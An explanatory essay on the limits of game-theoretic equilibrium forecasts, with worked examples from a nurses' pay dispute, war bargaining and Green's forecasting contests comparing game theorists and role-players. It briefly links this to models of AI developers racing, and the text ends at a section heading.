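# Why equilibrium predictions fail in real disputes, and what that means for AI race models

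## What an equilibrium is and how it becomes a forecast

Game theory is the formal study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, as in wage bargaining, elections, arms races, treaty talks and chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field by the outcomes that rational players jointly produce, which they may not have intended. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, trace it back to an 1838 study of two competing firms, but it became a distinct field in 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A few years later John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. Analysts applied the theory to war and politics in the 1950s and 1960s, and economists rebuilt much of their subject around it from the 1970s. AI policy researchers now use it to ask whether rival developers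 will trade safety for speed.

To make an equilibrium prediction, an analyst first describes a dispute as a game. The analyst then finds an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no party would gain by changing only its own choice, and forecasts that the parties will make those choices. The second stage is mathematics, but much of what follows depends on the first, which mostly isn't.

### Three small games

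A game has two or more players, each with at least two strategies to choose from. A strategy is a complete plan for every decision the player might face. Every combination of strategies leads to an outcome, and each player assigns that outcome a payoff, which is a number for how much they value it. The payoff reflects everything the player cares about, including money, guilt, pride and concern for the other side. A rational player picks the strategy that brings the highest payoff, given what they expect the others to do.

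The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects and cannot convict either of a serious crime unless one testifies against the other. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 testifies** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other suspect stays silent, testifying brings 3 instead of 2. If the other testifies, it brings 1 instead of 0. Testifying is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do. Both suspects testify and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had stayed silent. Their choices also form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of one strategy per player where no player gains by changing only their own. This outcome is about as easy to forecast as any, because neither suspect's choice depends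 on what they expect the other to do.

The stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, is less obliging. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives it these payoffs:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

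Neither player has a dominant strategy here. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them.

In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Swerving alone is humiliating, and if neither swerves they crash. These numbers fit the story:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 drives on |
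|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 drives on** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now the equilibria are the two cells where the drivers do different things. Each driver would like to be the one who drives on.

Chicken also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans to choose at random with set probabilities. Suppose player 2 swerves with probability p. Player 1 then expects 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p from swerving and 3p from driving on, and the two are equal when p is one half. If both drivers swerve half the time, neither can do better by changing, and they crash in a quarter of their meetings. (The stag hunt also has a mixed equilibrium at one half.) To find the equilibria in the tables above, an analyst only has to get each player's ranking of the outcomes right, but finding a mixed equilibrium also requires getting the size of the gaps between payoffs right.

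Some games have only a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. A predictable player could be exploited, so both choose at random with equal odds. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concentrated on zero-sum games, but most disputes are not zero-sum, since both sides usually lose something in a strike or a war that a settlement would have saved.

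### From a pay dispute to a forecast

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used a real dispute between nurses and their management as one of several test cases. The nurses had gone on strike, angry that management was offering them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A government agency appointed a mediator. An analyst could model the dispute as the game below, whose payoffs are illustrative and not Green's.

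The modeler has to decide who the players are. When Green had people act out the dispute, he gave them five roles: two for management, two for the union, and one for the mediator. A manageable game has two players, the union and management. Using only these two assumes that each side wants one thing and that the mediator makes no difference.

The options need the same simplifying. Suppose management can offer a low rise or a high one that matches what the other staff got, and the union can accept or stay on strike. Real negotiators can also phase a rise in, trade it against working conditions or stall. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, show how much this step changes even the stag hunt. The textbook version they examine reduces Rousseau's hunting party to two people, makes them choose at the same moment, and drops any concern for reputation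 or the next hunt, all of which the textbook describes as filling in "a few details".

Then there is the order of moves. As Turocy and von Stengel explain, a model of bargaining as a series of choices has to specify in advance who gets to make an offer at a given time. Few real talks come with such a rule. Let management make one final offer, and assume for now that each side knows the other's payoffs, which are these:

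| Outcome | Management | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Union accepts the low rise | 3 | 1 |
| Union accepts the high rise | 2 | 3 |
| Strike continues | 0 | 0 |

If neither side randomises, the Nash equilibria of this game lead to two different outcomes. In one, management offers the low rise and the union accepts. In the other, the union plans to refuse a low offer, so management offers the high rise and the union accepts. Analysts usually choose between them by looking for the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. Once management has made a low offer, the union gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so management need not believe the threat, and the analyst forecasts a low rise.

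But a union that has to bargain again next year might well refuse, even if that leaves it worse off now, so that management believes it next time. The analyst left next year's bargaining out of the game. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer argue that, in general, the mathematics supplies several solution concepts, and the analyst needs the informal story about the situation to choose among them.

Small changes to the inputs reverse the forecast:

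- Suppose the nurses resent the comparison with their colleagues so much that accepting the low rise is worth −1 to them instead of 1. They would now refuse it, management can see this, and the forecast becomes a high rise.
- Keep the original payoffs but let the union make the final demand. It demands the high rise, and management accepts because 2 beats 0.
- Suppose management does not know how resentful the nurses are, and puts the chance that they would refuse a low offer at q. A low offer is then worth 3(1 − q) to management and a high offer is worth 2, so management gambles on the low offer if q is below one third. With probability q, the strike goes on.

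The strike can continue only in the last version, because the nurses have private information there. Private information is something that affects the dispute and that only one party knows. An analyst who assumes both sides have full information in this game rules out a longer strike before learning anything about the nurses.

Management's final offer is, in simplified form, a game that Weibull (2000) analyses in *Testing game theory*. A proposer can offer to split some money equally or to keep 90 per cent, and the responder can refuse the lopsided split, in which case both get nothing. The standard forecast is that the proposer offers 10 per cent and the responder takes it. Weibull counts five assumptions behind this forecast: (1) the responder prefers 10 per cent to nothing; (2) the responder acts on that preference; (3) the proposer knows both of these things, or is confident enough of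 them; (4) the proposer prefers 90 per cent to half; and (5) the proposer acts on that preference. If the forecast fails, at least one of the five is false, but the failure alone does not show which. Weibull suspects the assumed preferences, which experimenters tend to stipulate and seldom measure.

This defence of the equilibrium concept is fair, but if payoffs include everything a player cares about, an analyst can explain away any failed forecast by deciding afterwards that the players cared about something else. Critics quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that the theory then has no empirical content. The objection is much weaker if the analyst fixes the payoffs before the outcome is known, but in a live pay dispute that would require measuring how strongly several thousand nurses feel about being insulted.

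An equilibrium forecast also needs a reason to expect the parties to reach equilibrium. Weibull finds two in Nash's doctoral thesis. One supposes rational players who play once and know everything relevant about the game, including each other's preferences and rationality. The other, which Nash called the mass-action interpretation, supposes large populations whose members play repeatedly and base their choices on what they have seen happen. Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, describes learning and adjustment as the traditional reason economists give for expecting equilibrium. This is a good reason in a market with thousands of similar trades. It is much weaker when one union faces one employer over one grievance, so a forecast there has to rely on what the parties know about each other, which is often what they are fighting about.

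### Three things a model can be for

"A low rise, accepted" is a point prediction, a forecast of which outcome will occur in a particular case. It requires every input to be right, or the errors to cancel out.

A direction-of-change prediction forecasts only which way behaviour moves when one condition changes and the others stay the same. In the version of the dispute where management is unsure about the nurses, let L, H and S be management's payoffs from an accepted low rise, a high rise and a continued strike. Management gambles on the low offer when q is below (L − H)/(L − S), which is one third with the numbers above. If a strike would hurt management more, so that S falls from 0 to −3, the threshold drops to one sixth. Management should therefore be less willing to risk a low offer when a strike would hurt it more, and this holds for any numbers in which L is above H and H is above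 S. But it depends on the structure of the bargaining, and the effect disappears if the union makes the final demand and knows management's payoffs.

Samuelson favours judging theories by predictions of this sort because a theory can identify a force that shapes behaviour and still be too incomplete to predict the outcome correctly. Theories can fail this test, and in bargaining experiments behaviour has sometimes not moved as predicted.

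Equilibrium analysis can still show which outcomes could be stable. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of an internet provider that can offer good or bad service under a contract that cannot specify quality. The provider always does better by giving bad service, so the customer expects it and does not sign. If the contract lets the customer cancel when service is poor, the provider no longer gains by giving bad service to a customer who signs, and "good service, signed contract" becomes an equilibrium. "Bad service, no contract" also remains one. The analysis therefore shows that the agreement could hold only with the clause, but not whether the parties will reach it. For someone drafting a contract or a treaty, knowing which agreements could hold may be more useful than predicting whether they will be reached.

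### What game theorists think the theory is for

Game theorists disagree about which of these uses their subject can serve. Steven Brams and J. M. Togman, writing about Northern Ireland in 2000, were among the more confident. They held that game theory and an extension of it can help political leaders predict how a conflict will develop. Brams told Green that events had mostly borne out their predictions, though he was judging his own work. Pankaj Ghemawat and Anita McGahan, who studied pricing by makers of large turbines, made the narrower claim that game theory should forecast best where a few competitors know each other well and interact repeatedly. Green points out that, read literally, this covers any pay dispute.

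Martin Shubik, a game theorist, was much more doubtful in 1975. The theory assumes that players compute accurately with almost no effort, perceive perfectly, know their environment completely and never change their goals. Shubik called these assumptions "peculiarly rationalistic" and thought they might suit backgammon or a rough model of a market, but not a family quarrel or treaty bargaining. Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in 1961 that one reason to have people act out a conflict is that no straightforward analysis will solve the problem or predict its outcome.

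Herbert Gintis, an economist who used game theory throughout his work, told Green that forecasting individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". He argued that this is partly because people behave much like the self-interested players of the textbook in anonymous markets, but often do not in face-to-face strategic dealings. In *The Bounds of Reason*, he treats game theory as central to understanding human behaviour but argues that it needs a broader social theory alongside it, partly because it doesn't explain how rational people come to share beliefs.

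Ariel Rubinstein goes much further. In an interview with Roell, *The best books on Game Theory*, he said that formal models, like fables, can change how a person sees a situation but cannot be used to work out how to reach an agreement between the West and Iran. He said he had never seen a game theorist give advice, based on the theory, that was more useful than a layman's. In the journal *Economica*, he writes that even early in his career he never thought of a model as "a tool for prediction". He admits that his views are extreme compared with those of many colleagues. They do seem too sweeping for the cancellation clause, where the model identifies a specific change to the contract and why it would work. His complaint is harder to answer when applied to point predictions, because abstraction removes details and, as the nurses' dispute shows, a single detail can reverse the forecast.

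Green met the same disagreement when he asked game theorists to forecast the outcomes of his disputes. Those who took part were right little more than a third of the time. Six declined because they thought the request misused the theory. One said the theory's aim was to help a player act optimally, and that what would happen depended on psychology. Another, using the game of chicken as an example, said you can learn several interesting things from finding that a situation fits the game, but not what real players will do or even how ideally rational players should react.

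## Why game theory often gives no single prediction

Game theory itself supports the last of those objections. Even if the parties to a dispute are fully rational and the analyst has the structure of the game right, the theory can allow many outcomes, or give a forecast that depends on a number nobody can measure. Emotion and short-sightedness would be enough to spoil many other forecasts.

### Too many equilibria

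Repeating a game usually adds equilibria. For example, two players might face a prisoner's dilemma round after round. Each gets R = 3 when both cooperate and P = 1 when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one point in the next round. It can also stand for the chance of another round.

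Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cooperation can hold if both players value the next round at least half as much as the current one. If either values it less than that, no equilibrium has them cooperating in every round, because even permanent defection, the harshest punishment available, would not deter that player from defecting.

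Even above the threshold, the players may still not cooperate. If each expects the other to defect in every round whatever happens, cooperating loses a point now and gains nothing later. Permanent defection is therefore an equilibrium at every discount factor. There are also lopsided equilibria. In one, both players cooperate in odd rounds, only player 1 defects in even rounds, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. Player 1 averages 4 points a round and player 2 averages 1.5, but player 2 still does better by following the pattern than by deviating if δ is at least about 0.85.

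The general result is called the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for any set of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player (1 point a round in this game). An analyst who learns that two rivals care about the future can conclude that cooperation is possible, but can't tell from that alone which of many possible outcomes will occur. In a model of AI development, racing and holding back can likewise both be equilibria of the same game.

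If both players know exactly which round of the rivalry is the last, the list shrinks again, and the only equilibrium outcome is that both defect in every round.

### What the players would have to know

Rational players who understand a game can still fail to reach any of its equilibria. In the stag hunt, suppose player 1 expects both to hunt stag, while player 2 expects both to hunt hare. Each makes the best choice given that expectation, so player 1 catches nothing and player 2 catches a hare. This can happen even if both know all the payoffs and know that the other is rational.

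In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what else the players would have to know. If every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows the strategies the others have chosen, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, almost directly by definition. The paper's main theorems cover players who are unsure what the others will do and have only a conjecture, which assigns probabilities to the others' choices.

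If two players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then those conjectures form an equilibrium. To see why, suppose the players are Rowena and Colin. Colin knows what Rowena wants, what she expects of him, and that she is rational, so any choice he thinks she might make must be a best reply to her expectations. The same reasoning applies to her view of him.

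With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The players also need a common prior, so their beliefs differ only because they have received different information.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can also reach an equilibrium by luck. But Aumann and Brandenburger show with examples that none of the conditions can be dropped from the theorems. Knowledge of conjectures is the demanding condition for a forecaster. If a union and its employer already know what each expects the other to do, they have settled most of what the forecaster was trying to find out. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of this literature, finds such justifications of Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts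 about the common prior.

### Learning that never settles

Players might instead learn to predict each other correctly by watching each other play. Foster and Young (2001) showed in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that this can fail even when the players are perfectly rational.

The example is a game of matching pennies played for treats. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. A and B play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

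Suppose A expects B to play tails and so plays tails for certain. If B is a good predictor, she expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Any pair of definite choices leaves one player wrong in this way, so both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent between the two options. Say the first ten days lead B to think A will play heads with probability 0.127. She would randomise only if her tastes for treats and money balanced exactly at that figure. Those tastes were fixed before the game began, and ten days of play can lead her to only a finite number of predictions, so the probability of an exact balance is zero, and on any given day at least one of them is predicting badly.

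This argument assumes that players ignore the future. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who look ahead and use any learning rule based on observed actions. The theorem starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their options, then adds to each payoff a small random amount known only to the player who receives it. With probability one, at least one player's forecasting errors never shrink to zero, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

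The players cannot predict each other here, but Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find that the long-run share of heads approaches the equilibrium share. That helps the observer forecast the share of heads over a thousand rounds, but not the result of the next round.

This result depends largely on the strictness of perfect rationality, under which the slightest difference in payoff rules out randomising. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) do not assume rationality. They assume only that a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, which real opponents seldom know. They call such adjustment uncoupled, and prove that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

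One of their proofs uses three players with two options each, where player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose each option half the time. Suppose player 1 has drifted away from one half and the other two have not. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, these probabilities would be the equilibrium, and a rule that always finds equilibrium would leave player 1's probabilities unchanged. Player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave them unchanged in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects their own drift, and the equilibrium cannot be stable.

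Uncoupled learning rules can still reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games that players can solve by eliminating dominated options. The zero-sum result is compatible with the failure Foster and Young found in such games, because average behaviour can settle while each day's choice stays unpredictable. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* later showed that if a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, random experimentation and memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach one. So learning can lead to equilibrium, but the result depends on how the players learn, which the analyst also has to find out.

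In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. Their simulated players used a learning rule that favours moves that have done well in the past, which experimental economists have found to approximate how people learn. Some runs settled on fixed strategies. Others cycled or became chaotic, with a move sometimes very likely and at other times having a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Play tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players' memories were short, and to keep changing when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long.

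Learning parameters fitted to experimental data suggest that real people may learn in or near the chaotic region, though most of those experiments used much smaller games. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the simulations and found that complex behaviour becomes more likely as the number of players rises. When the players' interests mostly coincide, the complexity takes the form of many possible resting points. Real disputes do not have random payoffs, and a feature as simple as a dominant strategy would make them far easier to learn. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that experience has brought everyone to equilibrium in a long rivalry with many options and several parties.

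### Bargaining with private information

War destroys lives and resources, so two states would both be better off if they agreed beforehand to the settlement the war would eventually produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders don't always do so.

In his model, states A and B dispute a divisible prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and they incur costs of c_A and c_B. If both sides are risk-neutral, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B is therefore better for both than fighting. Because both costs are positive, this bargaining range always exists.

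Private information can stop two states from finding a settlement they both prefer to war. Let A's chance of winning be 0.6 and its cost of war 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A. B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A puts the chance of the higher cost at q and makes one demand, which B can accept or fight over. B accepts a demand of up to 0.7 if its cost is 0.1, and up to 0.9 if its cost is 0.3 (assuming it accepts when indifferent).

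| A's demand | Who accepts | What A expects to get | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Either type of B | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Only the high-cost B | 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q | 1 − q |

A does better with the larger demand when 0.5 + 0.4q exceeds 0.7, that is, when q is above 0.5. At q = 0.49, A demands 0.7 and there is no war, but at q = 0.51, A demands 0.9 and the chance of war is 49 per cent. No analyst could measure a government's beliefs finely enough to tell these two cases apart.

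A can't learn B's cost by asking, because B would claim the low cost whichever cost it had, and A knows this. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia's warning was true, but it had little effect. Fearon argues that to be believed, a signal must carry a cost that would deter a less determined state. Mobilising troops can send such a signal, but it works partly by creating a real risk of war.

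Fearon's other main explanation does not depend on private information. A rising state may be unable to promise credibly not to exploit its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. A concession that shifts power creates the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not trust Stalin to stop there.

Fearon concedes that private information is always present in international politics, so it can't by itself explain why bargaining fails in one crisis and succeeds in another. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, turns this into an argument about prediction. (The error term is the part of a statistical model that its variables leave unexplained.) When state A makes a demand of state B, it already allows for everything it knows about B's willingness to fight. If the crisis still becomes a war,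 the cause must be something A did not know, and a researcher who knows no more than A did can't know it either. Gartzke concludes that theory can identify many pairs of states that won't fight, because they have no quarrel or no means of fighting, but may do little better than chance at predicting which serious crises will become wars.

That last step is too strong, and the original case for it rested partly on a mistaken numerical example, in which Gartzke had war following half the time. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected the example. The prize is 100, each side has an even chance of winning, A's cost is 20, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. A's best demand then produces war with probability ½ − 10/C, which is 30 per cent when C is 50, 10 per cent when C is 25, and zero when C is 20. Spreading out B's possible costs removes the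 sudden jump in the earlier example, but the forecast still depends on C, which researchers can hardly measure.

So a well-informed analyst could do better than a coin toss. In the two-cost example, if q is known to be 0.9, a forecast of peace will be right nine times in ten, but nobody with A's information can tell in advance which crises will end in war. Gartzke's argument also requires that leaders' beliefs be correct on average. If leaders are consistently biased, an outsider could in principle predict better than they do. There is some reason to think they are biased. A rational leader who meets unexpected resistance should lower their estimate of the chance of winning a war, yet Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing so in an international crisis.

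Theorists also disagree about the rules of the bargaining. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proposed a class of models in which war never happens in equilibrium, even when both sides are optimistic about winning. Slantchev and Tarar dispute what these models imply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2010).

### Parties who see different games

In Fearon's model, A is unsure of B's cost but knows the two values it could take and the odds of each. Parties to a real dispute can know less than that. One side may not have thought of an option the other is about to use, or may be wrong about what the dispute is over. Peter Bennett, an operational researcher, introduced the term "hypergame" in 1977 for such a situation, which he modelled as a set of games, one for each party's view of the dispute.

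With Malcolm Dando, Bennett applied the idea to the fall of France in 1940. French planners expected Germany to attack either across the fortified Maginot Line or through the Belgian plain, and thought the wooded Ardennes close to impassable for a large armoured force. Sending their best mobile troops north into Belgium was a sensible reply in the game as they understood it. Germany saw a third option and attacked through the Ardennes. An analyst who solved the French version of the game would have left out that attack.

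In many disputes, the parties seem to see different games, which makes forecasting harder. The analyst has to work out what game each party thinks it is playing and, strictly speaking, what game each party thinks the other is playing. This is easier to do after the dispute, when everyone knows which option the losing side overlooked.

### How far the range narrows

Game theorists have several replies. One is to refine the definition of equilibrium so that fewer outcomes qualify. In the nurses' dispute, subgame perfection ruled out an empty threat and left a single forecast. But it doesn't rule out the cooperative, lopsided or hostile equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above. Permanent defection is itself an equilibrium from any point onwards, so the threat of it is believable.

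Refinements can also disagree with each other. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten considered two criteria for games like the stag hunt. One selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, and the other selects the one that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. If the value of a hare rises from 1 to 1.5, the first criterion selects stag, because hunting stag together is still better for both. The second selects hare, because hunting stag is now worth trying only if the other hunter is at least 75 per cent likely to join in.

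Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate on focal points, outcomes that stand out for reasons the payoffs don't capture. When he asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York with no chance to communicate, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Focal points can narrow a huge number of equilibria to one or two. But they depend on shared habits and culture, so the analyst has to know what stands out to the people involved. They are also less reliable when interests conflict. Nurses may think the obvious pay rise is the one junior doctors got, while their managers think it is last year's figure.

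Robustness analysis instead varies the uncertain inputs and keeps only the conclusions that hold throughout. In the worked example, let A's cost of war be c instead of 0.1. A then makes the risky demand when q is above (0.1 + c)/(0.3 + c). This threshold doesn't depend on A's chance of winning, so in this model an analyst can be quite wrong about who is stronger without affecting the forecast of war. If c could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, the threshold lies between 0.43 and 0.6. When q is below 0.43, the model predicts peace for every c in that range. When q is above 0.6, A always makes the risky demand, and the chance of war is 1 − q, or less than 40 per cent. When q is between 0.43 and 0.6, A might make either demand, depending on c.

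A higher c always raises the threshold, so the direction of change stays the same throughout, as it did in the nurses' dispute. But Coletta and Gartzke warn that in real crises A's cost and the likely range of B's costs may change together.

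## Game theorists, role-players and analogies tested on real disputes

Even if game theory leaves several outcomes open, studying it might make someone a better forecaster by training them to spot an empty threat or to ask who loses most from delay. Before 2002 there was almost no evidence on whether it does. Green emailed the 474 addresses he had used to recruit game theorists, asking for studies of how well the theory predicts real conflicts. None of the 18 replies contained substantive evidence, so his own contest was close to the first attempt to test this.

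### The 2002 contest

Green used six real disputes, described so that participants were unlikely to recognise them. All the forecasters read the same short descriptions and chose from the same lists of possible decisions.

In the Artists' Protest, members of an artists' union in a rich country had occupied a major gallery and demanded generous financial support from the government. Forecasters had six options for the outcome. The country was the Netherlands, and the government gave in. In the 55% Pay Plan, players in America's National Football League wanted 55 per cent of gross revenues and threatened to strike. The options were no strike, a strike that affected only preseason games, one that took up less than half of the regular season, and one that took up at least half. The players struck for most of the regular season.

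The nurses' pay dispute was another of the six. The other three were about business decisions. In Distribution Channel, an appliance maker asked a supermarket chain to sell its products under an unusual arrangement. In Zenith Investment, a steelmaker decided how many expensive new plants to buy. In the last, the board of a drug company decided what to do about Panalba, a drug that set the company's profits against its customers' health.

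Three groups made forecasts. The first, mostly students, used unaided judgement, meaning they read about the dispute and chose the decision they thought most likely, without a formal method.

The second group, also mostly students, acted the disputes out. Each person read about their role and then the situation, before meeting the other characters and improvising until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In the nurses' dispute, the two sides could meet formally or talk in private, but had to accept the mediator's help if they had not agreed within 30 minutes. The decision from each role-play counted as one forecast.

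For the third group, Green invited 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society. Ninety-five refused, most because they were busy. Another 51 promised answers or asked for more information and then sent nothing usable. Only 21 returned at least one completed questionnaire, and together they made 99 usable forecasts.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. Chance is the probability of picking the right decision at random, and the averages weight each dispute equally.

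| Dispute | Role-playing | Game theorists | Unaided judgement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 29 (14) | 6 (18) | 5 (39) | 17 |
| Distribution Channel | 75 (12) | 31 (13) | 5 (42) | 33 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 60 (10) | 29 (17) | 27 (15) | 25 |
| Zenith Investment | 59 (17) | 22 (18) | 29 (21) | 33 |
| Panalba | 76 (83) | 84 (19) | 34 (68) | 20 |
| Nurses' dispute | 82 (22) | 50 (14) | 68 (22) | 33 |
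| **Average** | 64 (158) | 37 (99) | 28 (207) | 27 |

The role-players beat the unaided students in all six disputes and the game theorists in five. They did badly in the artists' dispute, though 13 of their 14 groups chose either the actual decision or one close to it.

The game theorists often expected the parties to commit to less than they did. Their most popular forecasts were that the artists would get a compromise, the supermarket chain would agree to a short trial, and the steelmaker would buy no new plants. The chain instead made a long-term commitment, and the steelmaker bought two plants. In the football dispute, 88 per cent of the game theorists correctly expected a strike, but they split evenly between short, medium and long ones, so few of their forecasts were counted as correct.

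The game theorists' lead over the students, 37 per cent to 28, comes almost entirely from the Panalba case. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated the averages without it and got 28 per cent for the game theorists, 27 per cent for unaided judgement and 61 per cent for role-playing. Guessing at random would also have scored about 28 per cent.

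Panalba should be treated separately because the only people making a decision were the company's directors, who shared a purpose, and the consumers on the other side were absent. Green, borrowing Gintis's distinction between anonymous markets and face-to-face dealings, notes that the directors behaved as self-interested actors. A forecaster who assumed that the company would look after itself could get the answer without working out how anyone would respond to anyone else. Game theorists may be readier than most students to make that assumption, which would have helped them most in Panalba because it was the dispute least like a game.

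### Objections and a second round

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several commentaries alongside Green's paper. Gary Bolton, an economist, challenged how Green had tested game theory and argued that role-playing depends on game theory, because designing a role-play takes some knowledge of it. (This account of Bolton's argument, and of Wright's below, comes from a 2016 blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability*.) Both methods do start with someone deciding who the parties are and what they can do. But the person writing the role-play does not have to put a number on how much each party values each outcome, and the nurses' dispute showed that the forecast can depend on that number.

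George Wright, who studies expert judgement, thought game theory was poorly suited to one-off conflicts and better at forecasting general market behaviour and laboratory games. He and Fergus Bolger had reviewed 20 studies of experts. Six found good performance, in tasks such as forecasting the weather or the number of tricks a bridge player would make, while nine found poor performance. Bolger and Wright concluded that experts do well when a task falls within their professional experience and good judgement at it can be learned. Unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, game theorists seldom get to predict a sit-in and then learn how it ended, so it would be surprising if they had become good at it.

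Two other commentaries, one by Paul Goodwin and one by Erev, Roth and colleagues (*Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*, 2002), suggested that game theorists may forecast some kinds of conflict better than others. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (2007), Erev and Roth's group made the related point that one well-chosen example can prove a general theory false but is a poor guide to how good an approximation the theory is on average. Estimating that requires something like a random sample of cases. Green's six disputes were not a random sample, because he and Armstrong used ones they could find enough information about.

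In his reply, *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) maintained that none of the concerns undermined his preference for role-playing, although he wanted tests on more disputes and a replication by advocates of game theory. He also suggested that if game theory cannot forecast, its other uses may be ill founded. That goes too far, since the analysis of the internet provider's cancellation clause was useful without forecasting whether the customer would sign.

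Green could test the suggestion that he had picked the wrong disputes. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped Panalba and added three disputes of types that game theorists had tried to predict. These were an employee's grievance over her pay grade, the telephone company Alltel's hostile bid for a smaller rival, CenturyTel, in 2001, and a 1975 confrontation in which Iraq and Syria massed troops at their border after Syria began filling a new reservoir on the Euphrates.

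Before giving talks on the research, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and conflict managers how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists, 40 per cent for student role-players and 30 per cent for students judging unaided. Across the eight disputes, the actual accuracy was 31 per cent for game theorists, 62 per cent for role-players and 31 per cent for unaided students.

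The game theorists did better on the new disputes, averaging 39 per cent correct against 26 per cent on the earlier five. Six of eight correctly expected Syria to release more water. None of seven foresaw that the takeover battle would end with Alltel buying the mobile phone business CenturyTel had originally offered it. The role-players were ahead in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the role-players would lead in all eight by chance about once in 256 tries.

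Combining forecasts widened the gap between the role-players and the game theorists. The most common choice was correct in seven of the eight disputes among the role-playing groups and in three among the game theorists. Green also checked whether he was marking too strictly, as the split over the length of the football strike might suggest. Five people who knew the outcomes rated every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. The role-players' choices averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3, while options picked at random would have averaged 4.1.

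### Did the contests test game theory?

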